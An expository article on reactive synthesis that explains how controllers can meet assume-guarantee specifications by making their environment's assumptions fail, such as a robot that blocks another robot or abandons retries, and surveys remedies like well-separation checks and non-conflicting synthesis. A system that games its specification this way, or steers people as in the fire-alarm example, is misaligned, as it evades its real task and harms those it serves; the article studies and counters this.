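Suppose the resident's door opens outwards and the delivery robot's parcel is heavy enough to hold it shut. The robot's objective is "if the door ever opens, the robot offers the parcel at least once while the door is open". The robot can meet this objective by waiting at the door with the parcel held out. It can also meet it by leaning the parcel against the door and driving off, because the door then never opens. Meeting a specification by making the environment unable to satisfy the assumption is called *assumption falsification*. Abadi and Lamport warned against it, but an ordinary assume-guarantee specification permits it.

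### Why an implication permits it

The statement "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" is false only when the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) write this as a table of payoffs, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| | Assumption violated | Assumption satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee violated** | 1 | 0 |
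| **Guarantee satisfied** | 1 | 1 |

Once the assumption fails, the system scores 1 whether or not it does its job.

Bloem and colleagues give the example of a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured during the match. The coach can work hard to win, or can injure a player in the last few minutes and be released from the promise. The owners accepted the injury clause to excuse bad luck, but it covers every injury, including one that the coach causes.

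### A system that never grants a request

Bloem and colleagues also give an example small enough to trace by hand. The environment sends requests, r, and the system answers with grants, g. The specification is

(G F r ∧ G (r → X (¬r W g))) → G (r → X g).

The assumption, on the left, is that requests keep coming forever and that after each request the environment waits for a grant before requesting again. The guarantee is that every request is followed by a grant in the next cycle.

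Now suppose the system never grants anything.

1. The environment sends its first request. (If it never sends one, the first part of the assumption fails.)
2. In the next cycle the system owes a grant and withholds it, which breaks the guarantee.
3. The environment must now wait for a grant before it requests again.
4. No grant comes. If the environment waits forever, requests stop and the first part of the assumption fails. If it sends another request anyway, the second part fails.

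The assumption fails on every branch, so the implication is true and the system wins with a score of 1. The system could also win with the same score by granting in every cycle, which satisfies the guarantee whatever the environment does.

A synthesis algorithm looks for any strategy that wins, and this objective ranks refusing all service as high as providing it. Incidental details can affect which winning strategy the algorithm returns. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesized a coffee-machine controller from one specification under 40 random orderings of its variable declarations. The tool returned a correct controller each time, but 22 of the orderings produced a direct cycle of four states, and the other 18 produced five states, one of them a redundant check of the button.

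Some tools block the simplest version of the trick. Many work with GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic that combines safety conditions with conditions that must hold infinitely often, and for which synthesis is efficient. The usual GR(1) game requires the system to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, much like Abadi and Lamport's "one step longer" condition. The system that never grants then loses at step 2, because the environment has not yet broken any safety assumption. But Bloem and colleagues show that the trick works again if the guarantee becomes G (r → F g), a grant *eventually* after each request. This is a liveness property, so at no step has the system broken the guarantee, while the environment must still either wait forever or ask too soon.

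The environment faces that choice because its assumption mentions g, which the system controls. If the assumption mentioned only r, the system could not falsify it, because in the basic game no output rules out a request. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives a more obvious example, the assumption that the system's output eventually occurs, which the system can falsify by never producing that output. The paper therefore accepts an assumption only if some implementation of the environment can satisfy it.

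Forbidding assumptions from mentioning the system's outputs does not fully solve the problem, because real environments respond to what the system does. Clients wait for replies, and a door stays shut when a heavy parcel blocks it. Even under ContrAgent's rule that assumptions mention only what the environment decides, a tool's results can depend on the agent's earlier calls.

### The robot that does nothing

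*Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) uses the term *anomalous* for controllers that win by preventing the assumption from holding. Its running example is a factory in which a robot arm carries two types of product from an in tray, through an oven, a drill and a press, to an out tray. The controller must keep finished products of both types reaching the out tray. No controller can do this if the raw material runs out, so the specification assumes that raw products of both types keep arriving.

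D'Ippolito and colleagues kept their model finite by letting each finished product turn back into a raw one. Raw products would therefore keep arriving only if the robot kept finishing them. If the robot never moved, arrivals would stop, which would break the assumption that they continue and leave the robot with no further duty. They acknowledge that a robot that does "absolutely nothing" is a valid solution.

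The loophole came from a modelling shortcut that looks harmless. The repair is to assume only that every product placed on the out tray eventually returns to the in tray. If the robot puts nothing on the out tray, this assumption holds trivially, so the robot still has to meet its goal.

They also propose two tests for telling anomalous controllers from acceptable ones. They illustrate the tests with an abstract system in which the controller can do its work only if an event *a* keeps occurring. Controller C1 first steers the system into a state from which *a* will not keep occurring. C2 always lets *a* recur and does its work. C3 can choose at the start to behave like either of them.

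The weaker test rejects a controller that rules out the assumption at a point where another correct controller would have kept it possible. C1 fails because it had an alternative from the start, as C2 shows. C3 passes, somewhat surprisingly, because if it takes the bad first step, the goal is out of reach and *every* correct controller must from then on stop the assumption from holding. It passes even though its own step created that situation. The stronger test, called *assumption preserving*, requires that a controller never prevent the environment from achieving its assumptions, and only C2 passes it.

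These tests apply to finished controllers. D'Ippolito and colleagues also give a condition on the specification that rules out anomalous controllers in advance. The condition is that no controller can falsify the assumption from any state of the environment model. To test this, an engineer can replace the goal with "false" and check that no controller can win. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, because the environment must be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does.

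### The well-separation check

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, developed a check of this type for GR(1). It keeps the assumptions, removes the system's initial and safety guarantees, and replaces its remaining guarantee with one that nothing can satisfy. Writing A for the assumptions, the system now plays to make

A → false

true. This formula holds exactly when A is false, so the system can win only by forcing an assumption to fail. If the system can win from any state that the environment can legally reach, the original specification is *non-well-separated*. If it cannot, the specification is *well-separated*. The request-and-grant specification fails the check, since never granting wins the altered game.

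The altered game is an ordinary GR(1) game, so existing synthesis algorithms can solve it. Maoz and Ringert also distinguish the worst cases, where the system can force a violation however the environment starts, from those where it can do so only from some later state. Their tools compute both a strategy that forces the violation and a *core*, a minimal set of assumptions that together cause the problem. The tool set that *Spectra* (2019) describes highlights the core in the engineer's specification.

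A failed check means the specification has a loophole, but the controller a tool returns may not use it. The check can also raise false alarms because it removes the system's safety guarantees. Conner and colleagues found such a false alarm with a simulated household robot. The specification assumed that the robot never carries two items at once, and the supervisor, the program that chooses the robot's next action, had a rule against grabbing an item while already carrying one. The check removed that rule, so the robot in the altered game could grab twice and break the assumption, although the real supervisor could not.

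Rewriting the six assumptions of this type to restrict the next state instead of the current one removed the carrying alarm from all seven specifications that were rechecked, and five of them became well-separated. Synthesis produced identical strategies before and after each rewrite, so the alarm in those five had come from the wording of the assumptions. The other two still failed because of a separate defect in how they handled retries.

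### How common the defect is

Maoz and Ringert evaluated their tools on 79 specifications and concluded that non-well-separation is "a common problem". *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) reports that synthesis tools often produce strategies that actively prevent an assumption from holding. This claim is more worrying because it concerns the controllers themselves. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) uses benchmarks from the literature to test faster ways of detecting non-well-separation and a method for synthesizing "kind" controllers that do not exploit it.

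*Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma'ayan and Maoz, 2023) followed 20 computer-science students, working in pairs, through a semester of building controllers for patrolling robots, a vacuum cleaner and a traffic junction. The students had strong programming backgrounds but no training in formal methods. Six of the ten teams reported non-well-separation. The teams mentioned unrealizability more often, but the tool reports that at once, whereas a non-well-separated specification still yields a controller. In many cases the students noticed the problem only after watching the controller run for a while. One team wrote that their specification was realizable but that none of the guarantees held when they ran it.

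Another team traced the defect to one assumption, that a robot's engine fault would clear in the same step in which the robot reached its starting point. The environment sets the fault before the robot moves, so to satisfy the assumption it would have had to predict the move. The robot could break the assumption just by arriving while the fault was still on. This is the same foresight problem as in the delivery robot's formula G (offer ↔ X open), except that here the environment needs the foresight. The team fixed it by having the fault clear one step later.

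Ma'ayan and Maoz studied small teams of students and deliberately did not teach them how synthesis works, so the results may not reflect industrial practice. But the mistake is easy to make, and the diagnostic tools did not always help. One team received a strategy of more than 150 states showing how to force a violation of the assumptions, and found it impossible to follow.

### Robots that stop trying

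Conner and colleagues studied specifications that software generates from descriptions of a robot's capabilities, such as moving, grabbing or placing an item. The supervisor chooses which capability to activate, and the environment then signals whether it succeeded or failed. They tested four domains: a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, the household robot, which had to deliver butter and bread to a dining table, and a quadcopter. The coffee machine and the delivery task each had two versions, which made six comparisons in total. Within each comparison, they varied how the specification encoded capabilities and how it treated retries.

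Retries need care because an environment that reports failure every time defeats any supervisor. One natural remedy is to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. For a capability such as moving, the first version of this assumption was

G F (active → X done),

where "active" means that the supervisor has activated the capability and "done" that it reports success. This turned out to be too weak. After a failed move, the delivery robot has to log the failure before it tries again. During the logging step the move is not active, so "active → X done" is trivially true. The environment can fail every single move and still satisfy the assumption, because a logging step follows each failure. The delivery specifications were therefore unrealizable, and so were those for the river crossing.

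The obvious repair is a memory flag, "pending", which goes up when the robot first tries to move and comes down only when a move succeeds. The assumption becomes

G F (pending → X done).

The environment can no longer use logging to avoid its obligations, and the specifications become realizable. But the flag lets the *supervisor* avoid its own obligations. Suppose a move fails and the supervisor never tries to move again. A capability reports an outcome only after the supervisor activates it, so no success can arrive and the flag stays up forever. The environment can then no longer satisfy the assumption, so the supervisor no longer has to achieve its goals.

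The strategies did that. In one, the robot enters a loop of three states in which it repeatedly tries to put an item down and never drives anywhere again. Conner and colleagues built an auditor, a program that searches a finished strategy for loops from which the goal is unreachable, and found twelve such loops in this strategy alone. The results below are for specifications with the flag and the assumption of eventual success.

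| Comparison | Well-separated? | Audit result |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine, no failures | yes | passed |
| Coffee machine with failures | no | passed |
| River crossing | no | passed |
| Delivery, doors not modelled | no | trap in all 44 trials |
| Delivery, doors modelled | no | trap in the one completed trial |
| Quadcopter | no | trap under both encodings |

The first row tests little, because that machine has no capability that can fail. The next two show that a loophole can exist without the synthesized strategy getting trapped in it. The 44 delivery trials are not 44 independent tests, since they combine two encodings of one task with 22 orderings of its variables. Still, the trap recurred in the larger delivery model and the quadcopter, which suggests that it comes from the retry pattern rather than a quirk of one task. There was also little sign of the trap during synthesis. For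 the smaller delivery task, the peak size of the synthesizer's memory structures was within 6% of that for specifications without the trap, though checking realizability took 1.4 to 2 times as long.

Conner and colleagues tried adding a guarantee that the supervisor must keep retrying while the flag is up. The strategy's behaviour did not change in either case they tested, including the delivery task. The new guarantee applies only while the assumption holds. Abandoning the move broke the assumption, so the supervisor no longer had to retry or meet its other guarantees.

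### Cycling without reaching the goal

The study also covers a failure that does not involve breaking any assumption. In the alternative treatment of retries, the specification drops the assumption of eventual success and weakens the goal. The supervisor must infinitely often either reach the goal or observe a capability fail:

G F (goal ∨ failure).

Here the supervisor cannot gain by giving up on a move, because there is no assumption about retries to falsify. Without the memory flag, only this treatment produced executable controllers under both encodings in all six comparisons. Conner and colleagues recommend it and flew a real quadcopter with the resulting controllers. When position tracking dropped out during flights, the supervisor logged the failure and landed the aircraft as intended.

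A delivery robot can satisfy the weakened goal without delivering anything if its gripper fails forever, or if the gripper works now and then but keeps failing. The specification does guarantee that the robot reaches its goal if the failures eventually stop.

In the trap, the supervisor causes the failure by not trying again, even if the robot's wheels work perfectly. In the weakened specification, the supervisor keeps trying, but recurring equipment failures can keep the robot from its goal. The auditor detects the trap because no path leads from the loop to the goal. It passes a loop with a possible exit, even if bad luck could keep the robot there forever, so passing the audit does not guarantee delivery. The well-separation check cannot find this second problem either, because it looks only for assumptions that the system can break.

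The definition of the goal also matters. The first version of the retry assumption made the delivery task unrealizable but worked for the quadcopter, whose specification accepted either a completed mission or a programmed abort. A supervisor could therefore meet that specification even if the failed capability never succeeded.

### When the environment is hostile

Synthesis treats the environment as an opponent so that its guarantees cover every permitted input, but the environment need not be hostile. Bloem and colleagues acknowledge that withholding every grant may be the intended behaviour against a purely adversarial environment. In much engineering, though, the environment of one component is the rest of the same system, so a component that satisfies its specification by blocking its neighbours makes the whole system worse.

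Even against a real opponent, breaking the assumption is a poor substitute for winning. Suppose a chess program has to win, assuming its opponent makes a move every turn. Checkmate and stalemate both leave the opponent with no legal move, so the payoff table gives both a 1, even though stalemate is a draw.

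## Methods that leave the environment able to meet the assumptions

Researchers have tried to close this loophole by changing the conditions under which the system wins, or by restricting the assumptions a specification may contain or the strategies a tool may return. Stronger methods tend to need more computation or reject more specifications, and even the strongest still lets a system limit what its environment can do.

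### Strict semantics

The simplest remedy is *strict semantics*, the usual GR(1) rule that the system must not be the first to break a safety condition. As the request-and-grant example showed, the rule fails if the grant is only due *eventually*.

A robot can also satisfy its specification by making the assumptions about its environment impossible to meet. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) discusses a robot that has to patrol two rooms joined by a door. The specification assumes that the door is open infinitely often and that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. The robot can walk up to the closed door and stay there forever. If the door opens, the environment violates its safety assumption, and if the door stays shut, the environment violates its liveness assumption. Since the robot has broken no safety guarantee,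 it satisfies the specification without patrolling the rooms.

An engineer could repair this specification by allowing the door to stay shut while the robot is in the way. Ehlers and colleagues rejected that as a general method because such cases can be numerous and hard to find. Having to list them by hand would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

### Assumptions that the environment can enforce

A stronger remedy is to accept an assumption only if the environment can meet it whatever the system does. The well-separation check tests this from the system's side. An engineer can also swap the players' roles and check whether the environment has a winning strategy with the assumption as its objective. *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, from the synthesis tool MTSA, documents a one-line command for checking that the environment can achieve the assumptions under any controller.

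Whether the environment can enforce an assumption can depend on where the game starts. Suppose a specification assumes that a resident eventually leaves a building, which has a front door and a back corridor. A robot can block the corridor once the resident is inside it. From the lobby, the resident can enforce the assumption by using the front door, so the assumption passes a check made only at the start. But if the resident enters the corridor, the robot can trap them there and violate the assumption.

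*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018) requires that, after every history still compatible with the assumption, the environment has a strategy that enforces it. Brenguier proves that the assumptions meeting this requirement are exactly those that no strategy of the system can make false after such a history.

Requiring assumptions that the environment can enforce rules out many reasonable ones. If two robots share a narrow corridor, each can get through only if the other sometimes moves aside, so neither can enforce its own progress. Under this requirement, a designer cannot assume that the other robot keeps reaching its destinations, even if that is all the designer knows about it.

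### Computing an assumption

Sometimes the designer does not know what to assume about the environment. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Barbara Jobstmann start from a specification φ that no system can meet and compute an assumption ψ that makes ψ → φ realizable. The assumption restricts the environment as little as possible, and the environment can enforce it.

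It is surprisingly hard to define "as little as possible". One of their examples, simplified from a real hardware design, requires a system to grant every request eventually, starting from the next cycle. The system must not grant in the cycle after a cancel signal or after another grant, so the environment can defeat it by sending "cancel" forever. Several assumptions might prevent this:

| Assumption | Assessment |
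|---|---|
| "cancel" is never on | sufficient, but the system can then ignore the signal |
| "cancel" is off infinitely often | sufficient, but restricts the environment even when there are no requests |
| after each request, "cancel" is off at that moment or later | too weak: it may be off only at the moment of the request |
| after each request, "cancel" is off at some later moment | sufficient |
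| after each request, at some later moment "cancel" is off or the system grants | sufficient, and weaker than the one above |

There are infinitely many other sufficient assumptions between the third and fourth rows alone. Sometimes there is no single weakest one. Suppose a system must either keep a light on until Alice arrives or keep it off until Bob arrives. Assuming that Alice will come is enough, and so is assuming that Bob will, but assuming only that one of them will is not, because the system has to set the light before it knows which.

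Their algorithm works on the graph of the synthesis game. It first finds every position from which the system and the environment could satisfy φ if they worked together, and forbids the environment's moves that leave this set. This step takes polynomial time. The algorithm then adds fairness conditions, each of which requires the environment to take a certain move infinitely often if the play keeps returning to the position where that move is available. Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, so the algorithm instead finds a set that would no longer be sufficient if any single move were removed.

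Chatterjee and colleagues also stated that, for a given starting position, there is a unique minimal set of moves to forbid, provided that every forbidden move would violate the specification outright. Brenguier refuted this with a counterexample in which the system sends one of two signals and the environment must answer with the matching reply. Forbidding the wrong reply to just one signal is enough, because the system can then always send that signal, so there are two equally small solutions. The algorithm forbids both wrong replies, which works but restricts the environment more than necessary.

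Brenguier's method can also weaken a designer's existing assumption. Suppose a sender must repeat each packet until the network acknowledges it, and the designer assumes that the network never loses two packets in a row. The synthesized sender is then not guaranteed to work if the network does lose two in a row. It is enough to assume that the network eventually acknowledges any packet sent repeatedly, and a sender synthesized under this weaker assumption can handle long runs of losses.

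A computed assumption describes what the environment would have to do for the system to succeed, but the environment may not behave that way. Somebody still has to compare the assumption with what Zave and Jackson call domain knowledge.

### Non-conflicting strategies

For robots in a shared corridor, the assumption is reasonable, but the strategy causes the problem. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck illustrate this with a six-cell maze in which walls separate the upper and lower rows except in the middle column.

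| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | robot's goal | passage | other robot's goal |
| **Lower row** | other robot's goal and start | passage | robot's goal and start |

The robot must visit both of its goals infinitely often. The environment controls the other robot, which moves first in each round. Each robot can move one cell at a time, into an empty cell. Since the other robot could defeat any strategy by staying in the passage, the specification assumes that it visits its own two goals infinitely often.

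Slugs, a standard GR(1) tool, returned a strategy in which the robot blocks the other robot. If the other robot goes up through the passage, the robot moves into the lower left cell and stays there forever. If the other robot waits at the start, the robot moves into the passage and stays there. In both cases the other robot can no longer reach one of its goals, so the assumption fails and the robot wins without visiting the upper left cell.

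A more sensible robot would wait for the other to go up and then step into the passage behind it. Once the other robot had reached the upper right cell, the robot that waited would go up and across to its own goal. The two would return in the same way.

Majumdar and colleagues call a strategy *non-conflicting* if it always leaves the environment some way to meet its liveness assumptions. Write L(f) for the infinite plays that can arise under a strategy f, A for the plays that satisfy those assumptions, and pfx for the set of all finite beginnings of a set of plays. The condition is

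pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ A).

Every finite play that can arise under f must therefore have a continuation under f that satisfies the assumptions. The strategy must also satisfy the usual implication from assumptions to guarantees. If the environment meets its assumptions whenever the strategy leaves it able to, both the assumptions and the guarantees hold.

#### Why another formula cannot express the condition

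An engineer cannot add non-conflictingness to the specification as another guarantee, because a linear temporal logic guarantee is evaluated on each infinite play separately, and non-conflictingness depends on which other plays were possible.

Suppose both robots stay in their starting cells forever. Either a polite or a hostile strategy can produce this play. Under the polite strategy, the robot waits for the other to go up and would then take its turn. Under the hostile strategy, the robot also waits, but it would seize the lower left cell as soon as the other robot went up. Only the polite strategy is non-conflicting, because under the hostile one, nothing the other robot could have done would have satisfied the assumption.

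#### The extra fixed point

Synthesis therefore needs a different algorithm. With one assumption and one guarantee, the standard GR(1) algorithm computes the system's winning positions as

νZ. μY. νX. (F_G ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬F_A ∩ Pre(X)).

F_G is the set of positions that the system must visit infinitely often, and F_A is the corresponding set for the environment. Pre(S) contains the positions from which the system can force the next position into S. μ means starting with no positions and adding them until nothing changes, and ν means starting with all positions and removing them until nothing changes. Z contains positions from which the system can keep winning, and Y contains positions from which it can make progress towards its goal. X contains positions where the system can wait as long as the play stays outside F_A.

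The formula does not distinguish between a robot that is waiting for the other to move and one that is preventing it from moving. Both count as waiting in X. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth, innermost fixed point:

νZ. μY. νX. μW. (F_G ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬F_A ∩ CondPre(W, X ∖ F_A)).

CondPre(W, S) contains a position if some move from it leads into W and the system can force the next position into W or S. The set W grows outwards from positions where the system can make progress, so every waiting position has a finite path out of the waiting area. The environment may leave this path, but the system must follow it whenever the choice is the system's. The robot therefore cannot park in the lower left cell.

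A system might still keep reaching its own goals forever along a route that blocks the environment from ever reaching one of the environment's goals. To prevent this, the method adds to the system's guarantees any assumption that such a route could leave unmet. This does not affect correctness, because A → (A ∧ G) is equivalent to A → G.

#### What it costs

For n guarantees, m assumptions and |Q| positions, the algorithm needs on the order of n·m·|Q|² symbolic steps, which is quadratic in the number of positions, like standard GR(1) synthesis. In practice it was slower, and its strategies were much larger:

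| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every standard strategy in this table blocked the other robot. This partly explains why the strategies are small, since standing still takes little memory. Majumdar and colleagues also tested mazes in which the other robot could jump over the controlled robot and move two cells a round, so the controlled robot could not block it. For the 3 × 20 maze, the strategies then had 3,926 and 6,000 states, although the new algorithm still took 163 seconds and the standard one took 37.

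#### Related requirements

Ehlers and colleagues had already set much the same condition for robot controllers in 2015, in a version that also covers safety assumptions. It forbids moves that leave the environment with no legal reply, and its strategies cycle through the environment's goals as well as the system's own. On a 32 × 32 maze with a moving obstacle and a door, computing a cooperative controller took 464 seconds, compared with 28 for an ordinary one. No cooperative controller exists if the environment can run into a dead end by itself and nothing can stop it. In that case, Ehlers and colleagues suggest starting with an ordinary controller and switching if play reaches a position from which cooperation is possible.

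The "kind" controllers of Gorenstein and colleagues meet a similar standard. They never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when doing so would satisfy the specification, so an engineer can use one without first repairing a specification that is not well-separated. Either requirement would exclude the retry trap in Conner and colleagues' delivery task, because the environment cannot report a successful move if the robot never tries to move again.

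*Obliging games* are harder for the system to win because it must achieve its objective whether or not the environment meets any assumptions, while leaving the environment able to achieve an objective of its own. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024) improves the known upper bounds on strategy size and on the time needed to find a strategy.

### Levels of cooperation

In their 2014 survey, Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches against four goals, and none of the approaches achieved all four. The goals were that a system should be correct, keep its guarantees as well as it can when assumptions fail, keep trying when it cannot be sure of success, and help the environment meet its assumptions.

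In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015) responded by ranking how cooperative a system is. One of their examples is a flight stabilizer that adds small forces to the pilot's own. It can guarantee a smooth flight only if the pilot's commands are well behaved, but those commands depend partly on the forces it applies. The stabilizer could therefore provoke the pilot into steering erratically and be excused from its guarantee.

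The ranking depends on whether the assumptions and guarantees *always hold* or *can still come to hold* at every point. Combining these conditions gives 128 possibilities, but many of these are logically equivalent, which leaves 15, one of them trivial. Bloem and colleagues illustrate some of the levels with a computer-repair contract. Whenever a customer's computer breaks, the provider must either deliver a new one or send a technician who repairs it and brings free printing supplies. The contract assumes that traffic blockades eventually clear, but the provider can also block the road.

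| What the provider does | Level of cooperation |
|---|---|
| blocks the road and does nothing else | meets the contract only because an assumption fails |
| blocks the road but keeps delivering printing supplies | meets the contract, and the guarantee can still come to hold |
| sends the technician with supplies | meets the contract, and the assumptions can still come to hold |
| delivers new computers but blocks the road | the guarantee always holds |
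| delivers new computers and leaves the road open | the guarantee always holds, and the assumptions can still come to hold |

The ranking is only partial. Delivering computers while blocking the road favours the guarantee, and sending the technician favours the assumptions. Neither outranks the other, so the designer has to choose.

A synthesized controller also moves to a higher level during operation when possible. For example, a system may have to request a sequence of actions once, and the environment might break an assumption by performing them incorrectly. After the environment succeeds, the system can protect the assumption by never repeating the request.

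Non-conflicting synthesis corresponds to one fixed level of this ranking. The full method accepts any specification in linear temporal logic, and its running time can be doubly exponential in the specification's length. That is no worse than ordinary synthesis from the same logic, but Ehlers and colleagues judged it unsuitable for robotics, so they developed their GR(1) version.

### Environments with objectives of their own

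*Assume-guarantee synthesis*, which Chatterjee and Henzinger proposed in 2007, treats the system and its environment as two processes, each with its own specification. As Bloem and colleagues explain it, the task is to find programs P₁ and P₂ that together satisfy both specifications, φ₁ ∧ φ₂. P₁ must also satisfy φ₂ → φ₁ if any other program replaces P₂, and P₂ must satisfy φ₁ → φ₂ if any other program replaces P₁.

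Suppose P₁ must send a signal infinitely often but never in two consecutive cycles, and P₂ must signal exactly one cycle after P₁ does. If P₁ signals every third cycle, P₂ could follow a fixed timetable one cycle behind. But this P₂ would fail with a P₁ that signals every second cycle. A P₂ that copies each of P₁'s signals one cycle later works with every permitted P₁, so it solves the problem.

Suppose P₂ must also never stay silent for two consecutive cycles. The processes can still succeed together if P₁ signals every second cycle, but no assume-guarantee solution exists, because P₂ would fail if P₁ signaled less often.

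This method suits engineers who build the parts of one system separately. It protects the assumption less well once somebody replaces a part, because the condition on replacements is again a plain implication. P₁ may satisfy φ₂ → φ₁ by making its new partner violate φ₂.

*Assume-admissible synthesis*, from Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, assumes that the environment pursues its own objective and avoids dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Majumdar and colleagues describe the method as solving one synthesis problem for each player. If both problems have solutions, the system's strategy wins against every environment that avoids dominated strategies. They regard this as a stronger assumption than their own, which is only that the environment reaches its goals unless the system prevents it. A pedestrian who takes a needlessly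 bad route home would violate the stronger assumption but might still satisfy the weaker one.

### Giving the environment instructions

In *Synthesis with Guided Environments*, Kupferman and Leshkowitz (2025) let the system tell the environment what to do. The system sets some outputs itself, and the environment sets the rest by following the system's instructions. These instructions may depend on information the system cannot see. For example, a clinic can direct patients to the first floor for a vaccine and the second floor for the pharmacy without asking why they came.

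This makes some otherwise impossible tasks easy. If an output must always equal an input that the system cannot see, no ordinary system can set the output correctly, but the instruction "copy the input" solves the problem.

The system must succeed for every sequence of inputs, so the method makes no assumption about inputs that the system could falsify. It does assume that the environment follows the system's instructions. In Kupferman and Leshkowitz's example, a film recommender fails only if somebody who follows its advice is disappointed. This assumption is reasonable where people want the system to succeed, but not where they have reasons to ignore it. The environment may also be physically unable to set some outputs, such as one that closes a gate.

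For specifications in linear temporal logic, synthesis takes doubly exponential time if the environment's memory has a fixed bound. If the memory is unbounded, Kupferman and Leshkowitz give a triply exponential upper limit on the time.

### Steering the environment

A system can leave an assumption satisfiable and still decide much of what the environment does. In the non-conflicting solution to the maze, the robot still determines which goal the other robot can visit next. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their condition presupposes a "maximally flexible" environment. If the other robot had to return to the lower left cell to recharge before continuing to the upper right, the robot waiting in the passage would block its way. The strategy would still count as non-conflicting, because in the model the other robot can continue without recharging.

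Suppose the specification for the delivery robot from earlier assumes that the resident eventually opens the door, and the robot sets off the fire alarm to get the resident to open it. The robot has made the assumption hold, so a test for assumption falsification does not detect the problem.

The ranking of cooperation levels would even place setting off the alarm above ringing the bell. Bloem and colleagues put a system that enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees at the top, because it does not have to rely on the environment. If the alarm always brings the resident to the door and the bell only sometimes does, only the alarm reaches that level. This order makes sense when the environment is another circuit on the same chip, but it is a poor guide to how people should be treated.

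One might instead ask for the strategy that restricts the environment least, as supervisory control does with its maximally permissive supervisor. Such a strategy exists for safety objectives but, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out, only for those. With a liveness objective, a robot that must eventually reach its goal can let the other go first any finite number of times, but not forever, so whatever limit it sets, a higher one would restrict the other less.

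Designers can rule out particular kinds of steering in the specification. They can add a guarantee that the robot never sets off the alarm. They can also list undisturbed nights among the environment's goals, so that a non-conflicting strategy must leave them achievable. Both approaches protect only the interests that somebody thought to include.

| Method | Requirement | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
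| Strict semantics | system keeps its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions | none beyond ordinary GR(1) synthesis | system can still block liveness assumptions |
| Enforceable assumptions | environment can meet the assumption whatever the system does | one extra game to solve | rejects assumptions that need the system's cooperation |
| Computed assumptions | assumption makes the specification realizable and is enforceable | polynomial for forbidden moves; NP-hard for the fewest fair moves | assumption may be false in practice |
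| Non-conflicting GR(1) synthesis | environment always has some way to meet its liveness assumptions | quadratic, but about ten times slower in the original maze tests | environment may be less flexible than the model; steering |
| Cooperative synthesis | system reaches the highest attainable level of cooperation | doubly exponential | ranks forcing the environment above relying on it |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | each process works with every partner that meets its own specification | needs a specification and a program for both processes | a process can still block a replacement partner |
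| Assume-admissible synthesis | system wins if the environment avoids dominated strategies | two synthesis problems | environments that make mistakes |
| Guided environments | system succeeds if the environment follows instructions | doubly exponential with bounded memory | environments that do not obey |

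## Goals that no strategy can guarantee

A delivery robot cannot make every resident come to the door, so no strategy can guarantee the goal "the resident has the parcel". An ordinary synthesis tool reports that this goal is unrealizable and returns no strategy. Some strategies are still better than others, though. Stopping at the house, for example, is better than driving past it. A designer needs a standard weaker than guaranteed success to rank strategies that can all fail.

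### Four standards for one delivery

Suppose a house has doors on opposite sides, and the robot has time to wait at only one of them. The designer estimates a 60 per cent chance that the resident has already decided to use the front door, a 30 per cent chance that the resident has decided to use the back door, and a 10 per cent chance that the resident is out.

| Robot's strategy | Front door (60%) | Back door (30%) | Out (10%) | Chance of success |
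|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait at the front | delivered | missed | missed | 60% |
| wait at the back | missed | delivered | missed | 30% |
| drive away | missed | missed | missed | 0% |
| go to the lit porch | delivered | delivered | missed | 90% |

The last strategy needs a light sensor. It works because this resident lights the porch of whichever door they will use.

Let S(σ) be the set of permitted environment strategies against which a strategy σ reaches the goal. Here that means the columns marked "delivered". Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies* (2023), define three standards by comparing these sets:

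- σ is *winning* if S(σ) contains every permitted environment strategy.
- σ₁ *dominates* σ₂ if S(σ₂) ⊆ S(σ₁), and *strictly* dominates it if S(σ₁) is also larger. A strategy is *dominant* if it dominates every strategy.
- σ is *best-effort* if no strategy strictly dominates it.

A fourth standard is to choose the strategy with the highest probability of success, which requires knowing the percentages.

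| Standard | Without the sensor | With the sensor | With the sensor, resident never out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | none | none | lit porch |
| Dominant | none | lit porch | lit porch |
| Best-effort | front or back | lit porch | lit porch |
| Highest probability | front | lit porch | lit porch |

Without the sensor, trying either door succeeds where trying the other fails, so neither choice dominates. Both choices are best-effort, but driving away is not. The definition does not include how likely each column is, so it gives no reason to prefer the front door.

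Aminof and colleagues prove that every winning strategy is dominant and every dominant strategy is best-effort. If a winning strategy exists, the dominant strategies are exactly the winning ones, and if a dominant strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones. Best-effort strategies always exist, so a tool that looks for one always returns a strategy, and that strategy is winning whenever a winning strategy exists. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) builds on the same comparisons to attribute responsibility for outcomes.

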